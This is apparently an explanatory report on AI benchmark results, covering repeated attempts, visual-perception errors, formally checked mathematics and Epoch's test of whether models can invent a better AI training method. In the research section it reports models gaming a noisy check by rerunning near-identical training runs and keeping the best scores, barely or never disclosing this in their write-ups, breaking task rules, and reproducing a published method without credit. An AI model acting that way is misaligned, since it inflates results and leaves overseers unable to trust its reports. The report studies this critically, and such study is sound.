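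GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try. Allowing four tries raised its score only to 97.9%, though if its errors were independent, at least one of the four would be right nearly every time. The model missed mostly the same questions on every try, so even a perfect checker would have gained almost nothing from the extra runs. Weaker models varied more. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite rose from 68.7% on one try to 83.6% with four.

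Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row. If every answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being correct, Astra would do this for about 70% of groups. It did so for 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. The formula for compounding errors can therefore underestimate success on long tasks made up of steps the model handles reliably, and overestimate it on tasks that include a step the model tends to get wrong.

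Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Longer reasoning did little about them. The table shows how often Gemini 4 Carbon got a whole group right at two levels of reasoning effort:

| Kind of question | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and step-by-step procedures | 55.1% | 97.5% |
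| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

A likely reason is that written reasoning starts from what the model has already extracted from the image. If its hidden states do not distinguish two overlapping keys on a ring, the model can count the keys repeatedly and still be one short. No check fails and prompts the model to go back, because every check relies on the same faulty reading.

A tool that enlarges part of the image might help, since the model would process that part afresh. The test gave models only the whole image, so it doesn't show how much of the problem would remain with such a tool. The 73% also applies to an unusual set of questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had failed. Individual volunteers correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they tried.

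*HumanSightBench* (2026) also finds that models are consistently weak at visual tasks that people find easy. It contains 2,876 short questions about images, designed so that models cannot answer them from general knowledge or clues in the wording.

The best models do better on text. Astra got every answer right in 98.3% of the groups of questions on mathematics and procedures. The smallest models made 111 of the 132 errors in carrying out simple procedures. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result but then wrote a different final answer. A program that copied the result into the answer would have prevented these 42 errors.

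### Mathematics, where a computer can check the work

Formal mathematics comes very close to providing the ideal checker. In a language such as Lean, each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program reports where a proof fails. A model can then repair that step and keep the rest. The length of a proof therefore matters far less, because an error cannot pass unnoticed from one step to the next.

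Kelly and colleagues cite recent formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a recent Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. A computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, however many failed attempts came before it. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses what they meant to prove.

FrontierMath, a test run by the research group Epoch AI, measures something slightly different. It requires final answers that a program can check, so a model can get credit without a complete proof. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, according to Li Shuiqing's (2026) launch report for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) rounds this to 98% and identifies it as a result on the revised version.

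Later in September 2026, Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That milestone combines successes from many runs, so it is easier to reach than solving every problem in one run. But the 97.6% result is strong evidence against the idea that models fail whenever a problem is long or difficult.

The score can't be credited to written reasoning alone. A model with access to code can also compute examples, test a conjecture on thousands of cases and discard it if one fails, and a single score doesn't separate this from what the model works out in text. Models that are strong in mathematics are also not always equally strong in other work that computers can check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's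 index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on the index for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

### Research, where results are noisy

Epoch also tested whether models can invent a new method for training AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and asked each to develop a better one. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique that has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

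Each model could write and run code and had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars. It could try an idea, measure the result, then go back and try another.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that broke the rules of the task, the figure fell to 15%, which apparently came from copying methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Owen (2026), in the longer report of the same title, puts it at 2% of SDPO's.

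Both models also misused repeated runs. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

The trick works because training results vary by chance. If a useless method's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on average. In Countdown, keeping the best of many attempts is legitimate, because a sum that makes the target is correct however many failures came before it. When the check is noisy, the same procedure favors lucky runs, and the best score becomes more misleading as the number of attempts grows.

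Epoch's staff therefore had to examine each result themselves. They could have reduced the problem by testing the final method on fresh runs that the model could not select from, but that would have exposed the failure without supplying a better idea.

Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging its source, but it still fell short of the paper's result. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text. These failures suggest that models have trouble carrying out a long research project, on top of any trouble they have thinking of something new.

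This is one task with one human method for comparison, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents have made progress mainly on narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions, but the researchers who originally worked on those questions rejected both results. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI research body, likewise describes companies where agents write code and run experiments while people set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

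In research, that judgment is the part of search that tools help with least. Fable 5.1 was able to backtrack, but it used that ability to abandon SDPO, a method that works, after getting several negative results while implementing it. In Sudoku, a repeated digit proves that an earlier choice was wrong, but a disappointing experiment may come from a bad idea, a bug, a poorly chosen setting or bad luck. Finding out which takes more experiments.
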